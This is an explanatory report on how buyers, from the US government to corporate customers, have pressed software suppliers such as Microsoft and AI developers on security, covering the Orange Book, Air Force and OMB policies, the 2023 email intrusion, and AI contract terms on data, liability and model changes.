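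Some delay was unavoidable because Microsoft had to clean up millions of lines of code and release new products, which customers then had to buy and install. Mogull (2012), in *Trustworthy Computing’s Impact a Decade On*, recalls that as a Gartner analyst he had expected customers to wait at least three to five years for real improvements. He regards SQL Server 2005 as the first big public test and says that it went years before anyone disclosed a vulnerability in it. Mogull was writing as a guest on Microsoft's own blog, but his timetable is consistent with that of Lipner, who had warned in July 2002 that the whole program would probably take a decade.

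Lipner told TechSpective that Slammer convinced him Microsoft needed a permanent security program instead of occasional pushes. His group turned the methods used in 2002 into a set of requirements called the Security Development Lifecycle, which senior executives made mandatory in 2004.

In October 2003 Microsoft's chief financial officer, John Connors, said that worries about security had distracted customers and sales staff from closing new deals (CRN, *Microsoft CFO Says Security Concerns, Channel Reorg Hurt Quarter*, 2003). *Security Dampens Microsoft Deals* (Galli, 2003) reports that the company had lost or delayed sales as a result. Unearned revenue, money from long-term contracts that a company has not yet counted as income, fell by $768 million in the quarter (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft Reports First Quarter Earnings*, 2003). Microsoft had expected a fall of $200 million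 to $300 million (InternetNews, *Microsoft Profit Up On Consumer Demand*).

Security explains only part of that gap. Connors also blamed an overoptimistic forecast, weak corporate spending and a reorganization of the company's resellers. The losses came 21 months after the memo, so they cannot have prompted it, but they may well have encouraged the renewed effort of autumn 2003, when Microsoft promised more predictable patches and began releasing them on a fixed day each month.

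### Other explanations

The worms would have given Microsoft a reason to act even if no customer had threatened to leave. They exhausted the response team, and Microsoft had to bus engineers to its support center to answer calls. But most of the callers were customers whose systems were in trouble. Because the worms and the complaints came at the same time, it is impossible to say how much effect either would have had alone.

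Competition from Linux is a weaker explanation for Microsoft's security effort in 2001. ITPro Today's *Netcraft* reports Netcraft's finding that Linux was gaining web servers mainly from Solaris and other proprietary systems while Windows kept growing. Gates mentioned Linux in his memo only as one of several platforms with security problems. Free alternatives such as Linux and Apache probably mattered more because they made it believable that dissatisfied customers could leave.

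Microsoft's move into internet services is a better-supported explanation for its security effort. Gates began the memo with .NET and called making it trustworthy more important than any other part of Microsoft's work. He wrote that if the company failed, people would be unwilling or unable to use everything else it was building. He gave the example of a corporation that was slow to do business online because existing systems were not good enough. This is a form of buyer pressure, but it came mostly from purchases that customers had yet to make, since they could decline to adopt .NET more easily than they could replace Windows once they depended on it.

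The terrorist attacks of September 11, which Gates cited, also drew attention to the security of essential systems. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, added a legal motive. In remarks that Purdue University (2002) published two days after the memo, he pointed to a recent National Academy of Sciences panel report suggesting that software companies should be liable for faulty security. Gates did not mention liability in the memo, but a company might not want to raise that subject with its whole staff.

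Microsoft's engineers had the methods before the company was willing to use them widely. They started the .NET stand-down, and they might eventually have extended it to Windows without help from customers, though their record up to then suggests that this would have been slow. Gates's memo began Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, and Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought it had a better chance than the others because it came from the top. Gates justified it to his staff largely by what customers would buy, writing that "All those great features won't matter unless customers trust our software."

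Even a small expected loss of business would have justified the expense, so the spending does not show that customers were close to leaving. Microsoft made a profit of $2.04 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2002. At that rate, the $100 million it spent was a little over 1 percent of a year's profit, not counting the cost of delayed products. An executive who expected insecure software to cost the company even 2 percent of its profit should have approved the security push.

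Customers, and the fear of losing future ones, probably turned a small engineering project into a company-wide priority sooner than would otherwise have happened. Nobody has published a record of the discussions in December 2001, so we can't tell whether Gartner, the calls with key customers or the worms influenced Gates most. Slammer gives some reason to think it was the worms. The SQL Server team had received the same memo as everyone else and had held its own security push, yet *Slammer Worm* (Cherry, 2003) describes the attack as the team's wake-up call, much as Code Red had been for the Windows group. Cherry worried that each product group might need its own crisis before customers saw the benefits.

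## What happened when the US government made software security a condition of purchase?

The US government was trying to use its purchases to get safer software long before John Gilligan warned Microsoft in 2002. In the 1980s, government teams began to examine and grade commercial products. In 2004, Gilligan's Air Force signed a contract under which Microsoft would deliver its software with secure settings. In 2022, OMB told agencies to collect signed statements from suppliers about how they wrote their code. The Air Force can show the best results, partly because it asked for something Microsoft already knew how to do and a computer could check.

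### Grading products with the Orange Book

By 1970 the military wanted many people to share one large computer, including people who lacked clearance to see everything on it. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but sometimes had to keep a mission secret. A Defense Department panel reported that no existing technology could keep secrets safe on a machine open to uncleared users. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), by Steve Lipner, who worked on the problem in the 1970s and much later joined Microsoft, describes how the Pentagon first paid researchers and contractors to build secure systems, then changed its approach late in the decade. The Pentagon would now publish criteria, commercial suppliers would build products to meet them, and government teams would evaluate the results.

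The criteria appeared in August 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or Orange Book. They sorted products into classes from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. In the C classes, the owner of a file decided who else could open it. From B1 upward, every file carried a label such as Secret, every user had a clearance, and the system blocked users without the required clearance even if the owner wanted to let them in. A B1 system would therefore stop an officer from mistakenly giving an uncleared colleague access to a secret file, which a C2 system would allow.

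| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1990 | Evaluations, 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Owners control access to their files | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | Finer control, and records of what users did | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | Labels and clearances that owners cannot override | 4 | 24 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | Stricter design, mathematically verified at A1 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | | 20 | 56 |

The counts come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product.

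The evaluators worked for the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), or for government-funded research centers. Suppliers had discussed the draft criteria with officials for years and thought they knew which products would pass, but IBM's access-control product, RACF, was rated lower than expected. A 1982 draft had named it as an example of C2, but in 1984 the center placed it in C1. People at the time attributed this to a missing safeguard that would have kept remnants of deleted files out of new ones. IBM's engineers thought the safeguard would slow the system too much, but a competing product, ACF2, had it and earned a C2 rating at about the same time. In this case the grades were useful to buyers because they separated two products that officials had expected to rank together.

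Other disputes arose because the criteria were vague. Evaluators and suppliers argued over whether a channel for passing messages between programs counted as an object that needed access controls. An entry from March 1988 in their online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security," so suppliers could not know in advance what to design for.

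The Orange Book asked for little documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on detailed design documents because they could not otherwise understand the products well enough to judge them. Suppliers' own documents were often incomplete or out of date. Lipner says suppliers added staff or hired contractors to write new ones, which satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers. A supplier could therefore spend heavily on an evaluation without making its product any safer.

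### Why few suppliers built the strongest systems

The center's staff expected suppliers to pass C2 quickly, move on to B1, which they called "training wheels," and then build the more secure systems the military needed. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above. Digital Equipment canceled its high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it. This was probably the project Lipner described to Frontline. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it.

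Commercial customers had no use for labels and clearances. Many government customers did not want them either, and the products could be very awkward to use. The Naval Research Laboratory tried the underlying security model on military messages and found the system almost unusable. The government had published a specification for very secure software without committing to buy any, so a supplier that met it took all the commercial risk.

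In 1987 a new government policy gave suppliers a firmer reason to take part in evaluations, though at a lower level, C2. The policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92," required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Suppliers completed at most four evaluations in any year through 1991, but 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. Most suppliers put their standard operating system through C2 evaluation, so agencies could hardly buy one that had not passed.

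Lipner thinks the policy worked in that sense, but the totals exaggerate its effect. More of the growth came at B1 than at C2, and he points out that repeat evaluations inflated the B1 figures. Meanwhile, suppliers no longer started new products aimed at B2 or above. The policy made C2 the normal standard, and suppliers had little reason to go further when customers could already buy their existing products.

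File permissions and the other features that C2 required are now common, though suppliers might have added them anyway. Attacks provide stronger evidence of whether the requirement worked. When independent researchers began demonstrating flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than the rest. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book in 1999. Its American arm was the National Information Assurance Partnership, the certification program that witnesses debated at the 2002 House hearing. In 2014 the partnership concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Robert Mines had raised a similar doubt at the hearing.

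Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, largely because the government was too small a market to change how suppliers built their products. He had worked for one of those suppliers and may give extra weight to their costs. But the partnership had no stake in those costs, and it gave up the Orange Book's central practice.

### The Air Force's 2004 agreement with Microsoft

Gilligan had told Microsoft in 2002 that he wanted better software. The NSA's Tony Sager then helped him find out how attackers were getting in. According to Nextgov, 85 percent of the successful attacks on military and civilian Windows systems exploited poor configuration or missing patches. Windows had thousands of configuration settings, which determined, for example, how long a password must be and whether ordinary users could install programs. Clint Kreitner of the Center for Internet Security,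 a nonprofit that publishes recommended settings, told SC Media that suppliers usually shipped products with the security settings off.

The Air Force had made this worse by letting each contractor and base configure its own machines. Gilligan said that the service had thousands of configurations and that technicians in most places installed patches one computer at a time, which usually took months (Lopez's *New agreement will strengthen network security*, an Air Force news report). He estimated that an attack on an unpatched system caused some disruption about once a week (iTnews' *Air Force consolidates Microsoft contracts to improve security*).

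Gilligan asked Microsoft to deliver Windows with secure settings already in place. Microsoft's government affairs staff in Washington objected that the government should not tell industry how to make systems secure. Nextgov says they resisted for nearly three years, until Gilligan met the chief executive, Steve Ballmer. The delay may have been shorter, since SC Media dates the talks with Ballmer to the summer of 2003.

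The Air Force and Microsoft announced an agreement in November 2004 that merged 38 software contracts into one and covered about 525,000 computers. Route Fifty's *Microsoft pact with Air Force could be model for DOD* values the agreement at $509 million and says that all the desktop machines would move to three configurations. Microsoft would help find vulnerabilities and distribute fixes, and would test its patches on the Air Force's configuration before releasing them. The Air Force planned to enforce what Gilligan called a "comply or you can't connect" rule within 18 months, blocking machines with the wrong settings from the network.

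Gilligan had once threatened to take business away from Microsoft, but he got this agreement by committing the Air Force to Microsoft for six years. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said in *Microsoft, Dell Snag Air Force Deal* (Fisher, 2004) that the contract gave Microsoft a financial incentive to keep systems secure. Ballmer followed the project himself. But a commitment of that size makes a later threat to leave less believable, because a customer that standardizes on one supplier's products has more to replace.

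The Energy Department had already bought a product on similar terms. In September 2003 it signed a long-term contract requiring Oracle to deliver its database with settings developed by the Center for Internet Security. Fisher adds that other organizations could choose the same version, so customers without bargaining power could benefit from the department's contract.

### What the Air Force got

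*Air Force Progress in Implementing Standard Desktop Configurations* (Heitkamp, 2007) reports that more than 425,000 of the 510,198 computers on the Air Force's main unclassified network were using the standard configuration by April 2007. The goal had been all of them by the end of 2006. Much of the trouble came from other companies' programs. Units had requested 197 exceptions, and over three-quarters of the incompatible programs either needed ordinary users to have administrator privileges or wrote to restricted parts of Windows. Fixing Microsoft's settings therefore exposed poor programming practices among suppliers that had not signed the agreement.

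Patching became much faster. Lieutenant General Michael Peterson, Gilligan's successor, said that the Air Force had cut patching time from 57 days to a day and a half because staff no longer had to visit each machine (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Every Second Counts*). Nextgov puts the new time at 72 hours. Code Red struck in 2001 about a month after Microsoft issued the patch, so either speed would have been fast enough to protect servers, while an organization that took 57 days would still have had vulnerable ones.

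Nextgov also credits the configuration with halving calls to the help desk and saving $100 million a year. The Air Force had predicted savings of $100 million over the whole contract, which cost about $85 million a year. The annual figure could be right, because it includes the time of about 50,000 support staff. But all these figures come from the Air Force or people who admired the project, and none of them measures how many attacks succeeded before and after the change.

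Computers with identical configurations can also all fail at once. Shostack's *Be Careful What You Wish For, Air Force* cited a recent British case in which the contractor EDS disabled between 40,000 and 80,000 computers at the Department for Work and Pensions while trying to install a patch. He granted that having fewer configurations made patches easier to test. The trade-off was probably worthwhile for the Air Force, because late patches had been disrupting it every week.

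Under the agreement, the Air Force got the same Windows with safer settings and a faster way to patch it, and at first only the Air Force benefited. Gilligan had asked Microsoft in 2002 to write its code differently, but the agreement did not require that. Microsoft's own security program was meant to change how the code was written.

### How the settings spread to other agencies

In March 2007, OMB tried to extend the benefit by telling agencies to put a common set of security settings on every computer running Windows XP or Vista by February 2008. The initiative, called the Federal Desktop Core Configuration, drew on settings the Air Force had developed with the NSA and others. It eventually included 674 settings and applied to about 3.7 million computers. OMB also told agencies to write the settings into new technology contracts and to make suppliers certify that their products worked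 with the settings.

Two and a half years later, Congress's auditors reported in *Agencies Need to Implement Federal Desktop Core Configuration Requirements* (GAO, 2010) that none of the 24 major agencies had applied every setting to all the computers concerned. Eleven had finished applying their own reduced versions. Six had loosened 40 or more settings, usually because the official ones disrupted older programs or the work of support staff. OMB had also set an unrealistic timetable, with plans due about three months before agencies could see the settings.

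Only eight of the 24 agencies had put the required language in their contracts, and three more had done so in part. At the other 13, the settings were an internal rule rather than a condition of purchase, so suppliers could still sell them programs that failed under those settings. The Air Force had one buyer and one main supplier, and it could refuse connections to its network. OMB was dealing with 24 agencies that had separate contracts, and some of those agencies had no approved tool to check their machines.

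The initiative still did some good. Officials at two agencies told GAO that it had protected their computers from recent malicious software, and ten agencies reported better security or greater security awareness. These reports were based on impressions, but they fit what the Air Force had found.

### Signed statements from suppliers

Secure settings could not protect agencies from an attack on the supplier itself. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to network software from SolarWinds, and installing the update gave them access to customers' systems. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the next federal requirement to that attack and several smaller ones. President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 called for better practices among software suppliers, and OMB memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to obtain an attestation from each supplier.

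An attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it follows specified practices. OMB took the practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which includes protecting build systems and checking code for known flaws. No government team had to examine the product, and no program tested its settings. A supplier that knowingly signed a false statement risked legal trouble if someone discovered it.

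President Biden tried to add more checking in January 2025 with Executive Order 14144, which would have required suppliers to submit supporting evidence. President Trump removed those additions that June, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains. On January 23, 2026, OMB withdrew the basic requirement as well. In memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB director Russell Vought called the attestations "unproven and burdensome." He wrote that they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and neglected insecure hardware.

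Vought left the choice of requirements to the agencies. They may still use the old form, and they may require a supplier to provide, on request, a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. But they must keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own policies for judging both.

*OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), an alert from Wiley, a law firm that advises contractors, says that the attestation requirement had created some uncertainty. Lipner, by then head of the industry group SAFECode, rejected the claim that the requirement was a heavy burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he wrote that suppliers only had to state that they followed the practices and did not have to write a special document to prove it. His main complaint was that OMB had asked for too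 few of the practices in NIST's framework.

Lipner supported the attestations even though he had judged the Orange Book harshly. They avoided much of what he disliked about it, since they concerned how suppliers worked and required little new paperwork. But he also said that almost any company with a mature security program would already comply. If so, signing changed little at those companies, and any benefit had to come from weaker suppliers that improved in order to sign. Vought gave no figures for the burden, and Lipner gave none for improvements, so "unproven" fairly describes both the benefits and the costs.

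Lipner has the better argument about what comes next. Suppliers could previously satisfy the whole federal government with one set of practices. If agencies now write their own requirements, suppliers must analyze and respond to each one separately, and less federal spending backs each requirement. Agencies would also need software experts to write the requirements, and Lipner notes that such experts are scarce. He urged agencies to keep using NIST's framework, which would preserve much of the common standard without an order from OMB.

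### The 2023 email intrusion

By the 2020s, many agencies relied on Microsoft to run their email as well as supply the software. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that the government set up in 2022, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred."

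When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and could forge tokens with it. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company stopped replacing such keys by hand that year after the process caused a large outage, and it had not finished a system to replace them automatically. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for company and agency accounts too. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had stolen the key.

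The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its staff had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that looked for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license, so a customer on a cheaper plan could not have set up the same alert. The Cyber Safety Review Board said suppliers should stop charging extra for such logs, and noted that Microsoft had recently stopped doing so.

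The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and found that Google, Amazon and Oracle all had protections against stolen keys or forged tokens that Microsoft lacked. Buyers normally struggle to get this information, but the Board had it because all the large cloud companies agreed to talk to it. The Board also quoted Bill Gates's 2002 memo and said that Microsoft had drifted away from it. Whatever change customers had helped to bring about in 2002 had not lasted without further pressure.

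The investigation itself led to one small change, the correction of a Microsoft post. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a likely explanation for the theft of the key, but it soon realized it had no evidence for an important part of it. It told the Board in November that the post was inaccurate but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated written questions. By then, customers had been using the mistaken explanation to judge their own risk for six months.

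### How Microsoft responded

Microsoft announced a security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board's report, but the report seems to have strengthened it. In May 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, sent employees a memo, *Prioritizing security above all else*, that cited the Board's findings and said the company would carry out its recommendations. The memo told them to "Do security" when security conflicted with another priority. Nadella also tied part of senior leaders' pay to progress on security, a step Gates had not mentioned in his 2002 memo. CRN's *Nadella To Microsoft* noted how closely Nadella's memo echoed Gates's.

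Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) says the company had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 years of work, more than 20 times Lipner's estimate for the Windows push in 2002, but Microsoft was much larger by then and had more products to secure. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* dismissed the company's claim that this was the largest such effort in history, because Microsoft had kept developing its main products this time, unlike in 2002. The Board had asked Microsoft only to consider holding back new features until security had substantially improved.

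Progress has been slower than the amount of work suggests. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) counted 28 objectives in April 2025. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. If there were still 28, ten are unaccounted for. Microsoft also assessed its own progress, whereas the Board had wanted the government's cybersecurity agency to check the large cloud companies' practices every year and publish the results, including the name of any company that refused to answer.

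Microsoft's older products still contain many flaws. A ProPublica story on Techdirt's *Renee Dudley* page describes a meeting in May 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model that Microsoft was using to search its code. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical bugs in SharePoint, which many organizations use to share documents, and it was finding them faster than engineers could fix them. This shows how much an evaluator, a checklist or a signed statement can miss, though not that the security initiative failed, since a much better search tool would find hidden flaws in almost any large program.

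The government got these changes without a credible threat to leave. The Board's recommendations to Microsoft did not include any loss of contracts, and replacing the company's email and office software across the government would have taken years. But the Board could embarrass Microsoft in front of all its customers, some of whom could switch vendors more easily than a federal agency. A dependent customer can probably get a lot this way, but only after suffering a serious failure.

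Ordinary purchasing put less pressure on Microsoft. After earlier attacks, the Biden administration had asked technology companies for help and accepted "free" security upgrades. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) argues that these upgrades were not really free. Accepting them can deepen an agency's dependence on the supplier. In 2024 FedRAMP, the government's program for reviewing cloud services, authorized a large Microsoft product even though its reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. Tony Sager, who two decades earlier had helped the Air Force work out how attackers were getting in, called this "security theater" when Dudley and Burke (2026) asked him about it for *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*.

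## What do corporate customers require of AI developers?

Companies that buy AI models mostly ask whether an outsider could steal their data, whether the developer will train on it, and when the developer will delete it. They ask much less about how the model behaves, and developers' standard contracts make the customer bear most of the risk if it behaves badly. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, has pressed its suppliers more publicly than most customers do, but it too has asked mainly for security and for features that new laws require.

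Suppose an insurer wants to pay $600,000 a year for an AI model that reads claims and drafts replies to policyholders. Before signing, its staff would usually go through the following items, in roughly this order.

| Item | What the customer gets | Who checks | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The developer's answers about its safeguards | The customer's staff | Security |
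| SOC 2 report | Evidence on whether safeguards worked over several months | An independent auditor | Security, privacy and reliability |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Confirmation that the developer has a system for managing security risks | A certification body | Security |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Confirmation that it has a system for managing AI risks | A certification body | AI safety, among other AI risks |
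| Data processing terms and audit rights | Limits on the handling of personal data | The customer, or an auditor it pays | Privacy |
| Retention limits and ban on training | Limits on keeping and reusing content | The customer, mostly through audit reports | Privacy and security |
| Indemnity | Payment for certain lawsuits | A court or arbitrator, after a claim | Legal costs |
| Notice of changes | Warning that the service will get worse | The customer | Reliability |

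### The security review

The insurer's security staff start with a questionnaire. They may ask who can read customers' files, how the developer stores passwords and how quickly it fixes known flaws. Answering every buyer's form is slow, so developers publish many of the answers. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* has audit reports, certificates and replies to common questions.

The SOC 2 report is the most detailed document there. SOC 2 is an audit designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, in which an independent auditor compares a company's controls with set criteria. A control is a routine safeguard, such as closing an employee's account on the day they leave. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, which OpenAI has, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period. For instance, the auditor could sample former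 employees and check when each account was closed.

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report runs from July 2025 to June 2026 and covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. Availability addresses reliability in the sense of whether the service is running when customers need it. SOC 2 also has an optional category, processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but OpenAI does not list it. The insurer therefore cannot learn from the report how often the model misreads a claim.

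Buyers also have to check that an audit covers the product they want. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products. Six fall under SOC 2, an ISO security certificate and an ISO privacy certificate, while the other two each lack one of the three.

A security badge can also be based on a company's own answers. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page says that a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, has evaluated its business products, but the badge is for Level 1, which is a self-assessment.

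SOC 2 reports are confidential. Even at a company that uses OpenAI's models through Salesforce, an employee must accept confidentiality terms on the company's behalf before opening OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report*. An insurer can compare two developers' reports privately, but it can't publish the comparison for smaller buyers that lack the staff to make their own. OpenAI also offers customers summaries of its security tests on request, including whether it has fixed the problems the tests found.

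### Certificates for managing AI

An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing security risks. The company must identify the risks, choose controls, make people responsible for them and review the results. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard as a set of requirements for establishing, maintaining and improving an AI management system.

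Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and called it independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. OpenAI says its AI management system covers its models and its consumer and business products.

This certificate comes closest of the usual documents to addressing AI safety. An auditor can ask whether the developer has considered that its model might give dangerous medical advice, who decided what to do about it, and whether they did it. But the standard sets no limit on how often a model may give such advice, so two developers could hold the same certificate even if one's model gave dangerous advice ten times as often as the other's. The paperwork for Orange Book evaluations had a similar weakness.

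OpenAI also offers different evidence for its claims about its models than for its claims about data. On the same page as its certificates, OpenAI says that independent auditors validate its testing and monitoring for data protection. It also says it regularly evaluates its models with benchmarks, adversarial testing and safety monitoring, but it doesn't mention an outside auditor for this. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* does mention independent red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, but their target is the company's infrastructure. A buyer who saw "red team" might easily assume that the teams had tried to make the model misbehave.

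### What the contract promises about data

Once the security staff are satisfied, the insurer's lawyers review the data processing addendum, the part of the contract that covers personal data. OpenAI (2025) publishes a standard version that took effect in January 2026. Under it, OpenAI may use personal data only on the customer's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. If someone steals the data, OpenAI must tell the customer "without undue delay," but the addendum doesn't set a number of hours.

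OpenAI also relies on sub-processors, other companies that handle data on its behalf. When it adds one, the insurer has 30 days to object but can't veto the choice. If the two companies can't agree on a solution, either may end the services that need the new sub-processor, and OpenAI refunds any fees paid in advance.

The addendum gives customers a right to audit OpenAI, but only as far as data protection law requires. The customer has to pay, may audit only once a year and must keep the results confidential. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of existing audit reports instead. An audit must also be necessary to confirm that OpenAI handles personal data as agreed, so the insurer couldn't use this right to find out whether the model treats claimants fairly.

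Business customers care especially about whether developers train on their data, because a model can sometimes repeat text it learned from. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training models on what a customer submits or on the model's replies. In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI promised not to use this content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agreed. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. An agreement that OpenAI uses for resale to the US government refers explicitly to training and allows it only for the customer's own benefit, such as adapting a model to that customer's work. Customers would struggle to detect a broken promise by using the model, so they rely largely on auditors and on the developer's fear of being caught.

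When a contract ends, OpenAI must return or delete personal data as the customer instructs, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. The May 2025 agreement gave OpenAI 30 days to delete all of the customer's content. Anthropic must promptly destroy confidential information, including customer content, on request, but it may keep copies that the law requires or that remain in automatic backups.

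Privacy demands can work against AI safety. The May 2025 agreement allowed OpenAI to use customer content to prevent abuse, and to keep abusive content after the contract ended. A customer with sensitive files might want to remove both permissions. But a developer that keeps no record of what people ask will find it harder to catch someone using the model to plan an attack, and most of that added risk would fall on people other than the customer.

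### Who pays when the model is wrong

In May 2025 OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, but it did not guarantee accurate output. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not guarantee accuracy either. Anthropic leaves the customer to decide whether an output suits the purpose and whether a person should review it first.

Both developers offer an indemnity, a promise to pay a customer's legal costs and damages if a third party sues, but only for intellectual property claims. The developer will normally defend the insurer and pay if the model drafts a letter that copies someone's copyrighted text, but the indemnity does not apply if the model wrongly tells a policyholder that the policy does not cover an operation.

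The copyright promise has exceptions too. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that Anthropic excludes cases where the customer modified the output or combined it with other technology. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude customers who disabled or ignored relevant citation, filtering or safety features. This gives customers a financial reason to leave those features on, but only where they fear a copyright claim.

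For most other losses, Anthropic limits what either side can owe to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had a similar limit, with exceptions for gross negligence and willful misconduct. If the model's mistakes cost our insurer $5 million, it could therefore recover at most $600,000, and probably much less, since neither developer guarantees accuracy and both normally exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI lifted that exclusion for breaches of its own security measures but not for wrong answers, so it had more to lose from a security failure than from bad advice.

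Customers take on more of this risk when they let a model act for them. OpenAI's terms of November 2026 make customers responsible for whatever its agents, called dots, do on their behalf, including purchases. Customers must also set limits and provide oversight suited to the task. If the insurer used an agent to pay claims, it would have to decide which payments an employee must approve first.

These are standard terms, and a large customer may get better ones. Anthropic's terms, for example, allow changes if both sides sign them. Negotiated agreements are usually confidential, so the published contracts may understate what the biggest buyers have obtained.

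### When the model changes

An AI developer may update a model after a customer has tested it and signed the contract. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to email customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do. Customers then had five business days to give 30 days' notice that they were leaving. They could also leave if an update materially weakened OpenAI's security measures as a whole, but the five days then ran from the update itself, so a customer who noticed the change too late had missed the deadline.

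Neither clause clearly covered a change in the model's judgment. If an update made the model more likely to reject valid claims, the model could still read documents and write letters as OpenAI had advertised. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice before it changes its terms, but that clause doesn't cover changes in the model's behavior. The insurer would be wise to test each new version on a few hundred old claims with known correct answers.

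JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) require suppliers to tell the bank before making any change that materially affects their services. This could cover a change in an AI model's judgment, but the bank would have to persuade the developer to accept the clause.

### JPMorgan's open letter

In April 2025, JPMorgan's chief information security officer complained publicly about the software industry in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). The letter was about software as a service, which suppliers run on their own computers and customers use over the internet. Most AI models reach businesses this way, but AI was a secondary theme of the letter.

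Opet argued that this kind of software had concentrated risk. Many companies now depend on the same few suppliers, so an attack on one can spread to all its customers. Over the previous three years, several of JPMorgan's suppliers had suffered security incidents, and the bank had to cut itself off from some of them. He partly blamed competition, which he said led suppliers to rush out features before making them secure. Bill Gates had described the same conflict between features and security to Microsoft's staff in 2002.

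Opet's main technical complaint was about how outside services connect to a company's internal systems. Companies used to separate the two with several layers of checks. Now an employee can connect an outside service directly, using a token. Opet gave the example of an AI service that organizes calendars and has permission to read the company's email. An attacker who breaks into that service can use its token to read the same email. The token both identifies the service and grants it access, so the attacker may not face a second check.

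Opet asked suppliers to give security at least as high a priority as new products, and to ship software with safe settings on by default. He also wanted continuous evidence that safeguards were working, rather than only an annual compliance check. He suggested arrangements that leave customers in control of their data, such as running the software on their own computers. He urged other customers to reject risky connections until suppliers offered something better.

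That last request could have mattered most, because it called for joint pressure. But Opet didn't name a supplier, set a deadline or threaten any particular contract. He also admitted that customers had little choice because software was often available only as a service, so a supplier could reasonably doubt that JPMorgan would stop buying.

Some readers thought JPMorgan's letter demanded more than it did. The letter does not require documents on training data, model development or fairness, but Tess Buckley's article for the trade association techUK, *Infrastructure for Trust* (2025), said that JPMorgan was now requiring them.

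### How suppliers responded

The banking software company Zafin replied within four days with *Securing SaaS in financial services* (2025), which said the company had built its platform from the start to meet such demands. The reply was partly an advertisement and committed Zafin to nothing new. In IBM's *The software supply chain was always vulnerable*, Dinesh Nagarajan of IBM Consulting called for standard controls across the industry and for checks that suppliers keep following them.

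In September 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance published a framework listing security features that every SaaS product should have. In *Introducing the SaaS Security Capability Framework (SSCF) v1.0*, Skoutaris (2025) explained that reviews based on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates focus on the supplier's organization. They largely miss the security features of each product, such as whether customers can get logs like the one that exposed the 2023 email intrusion.

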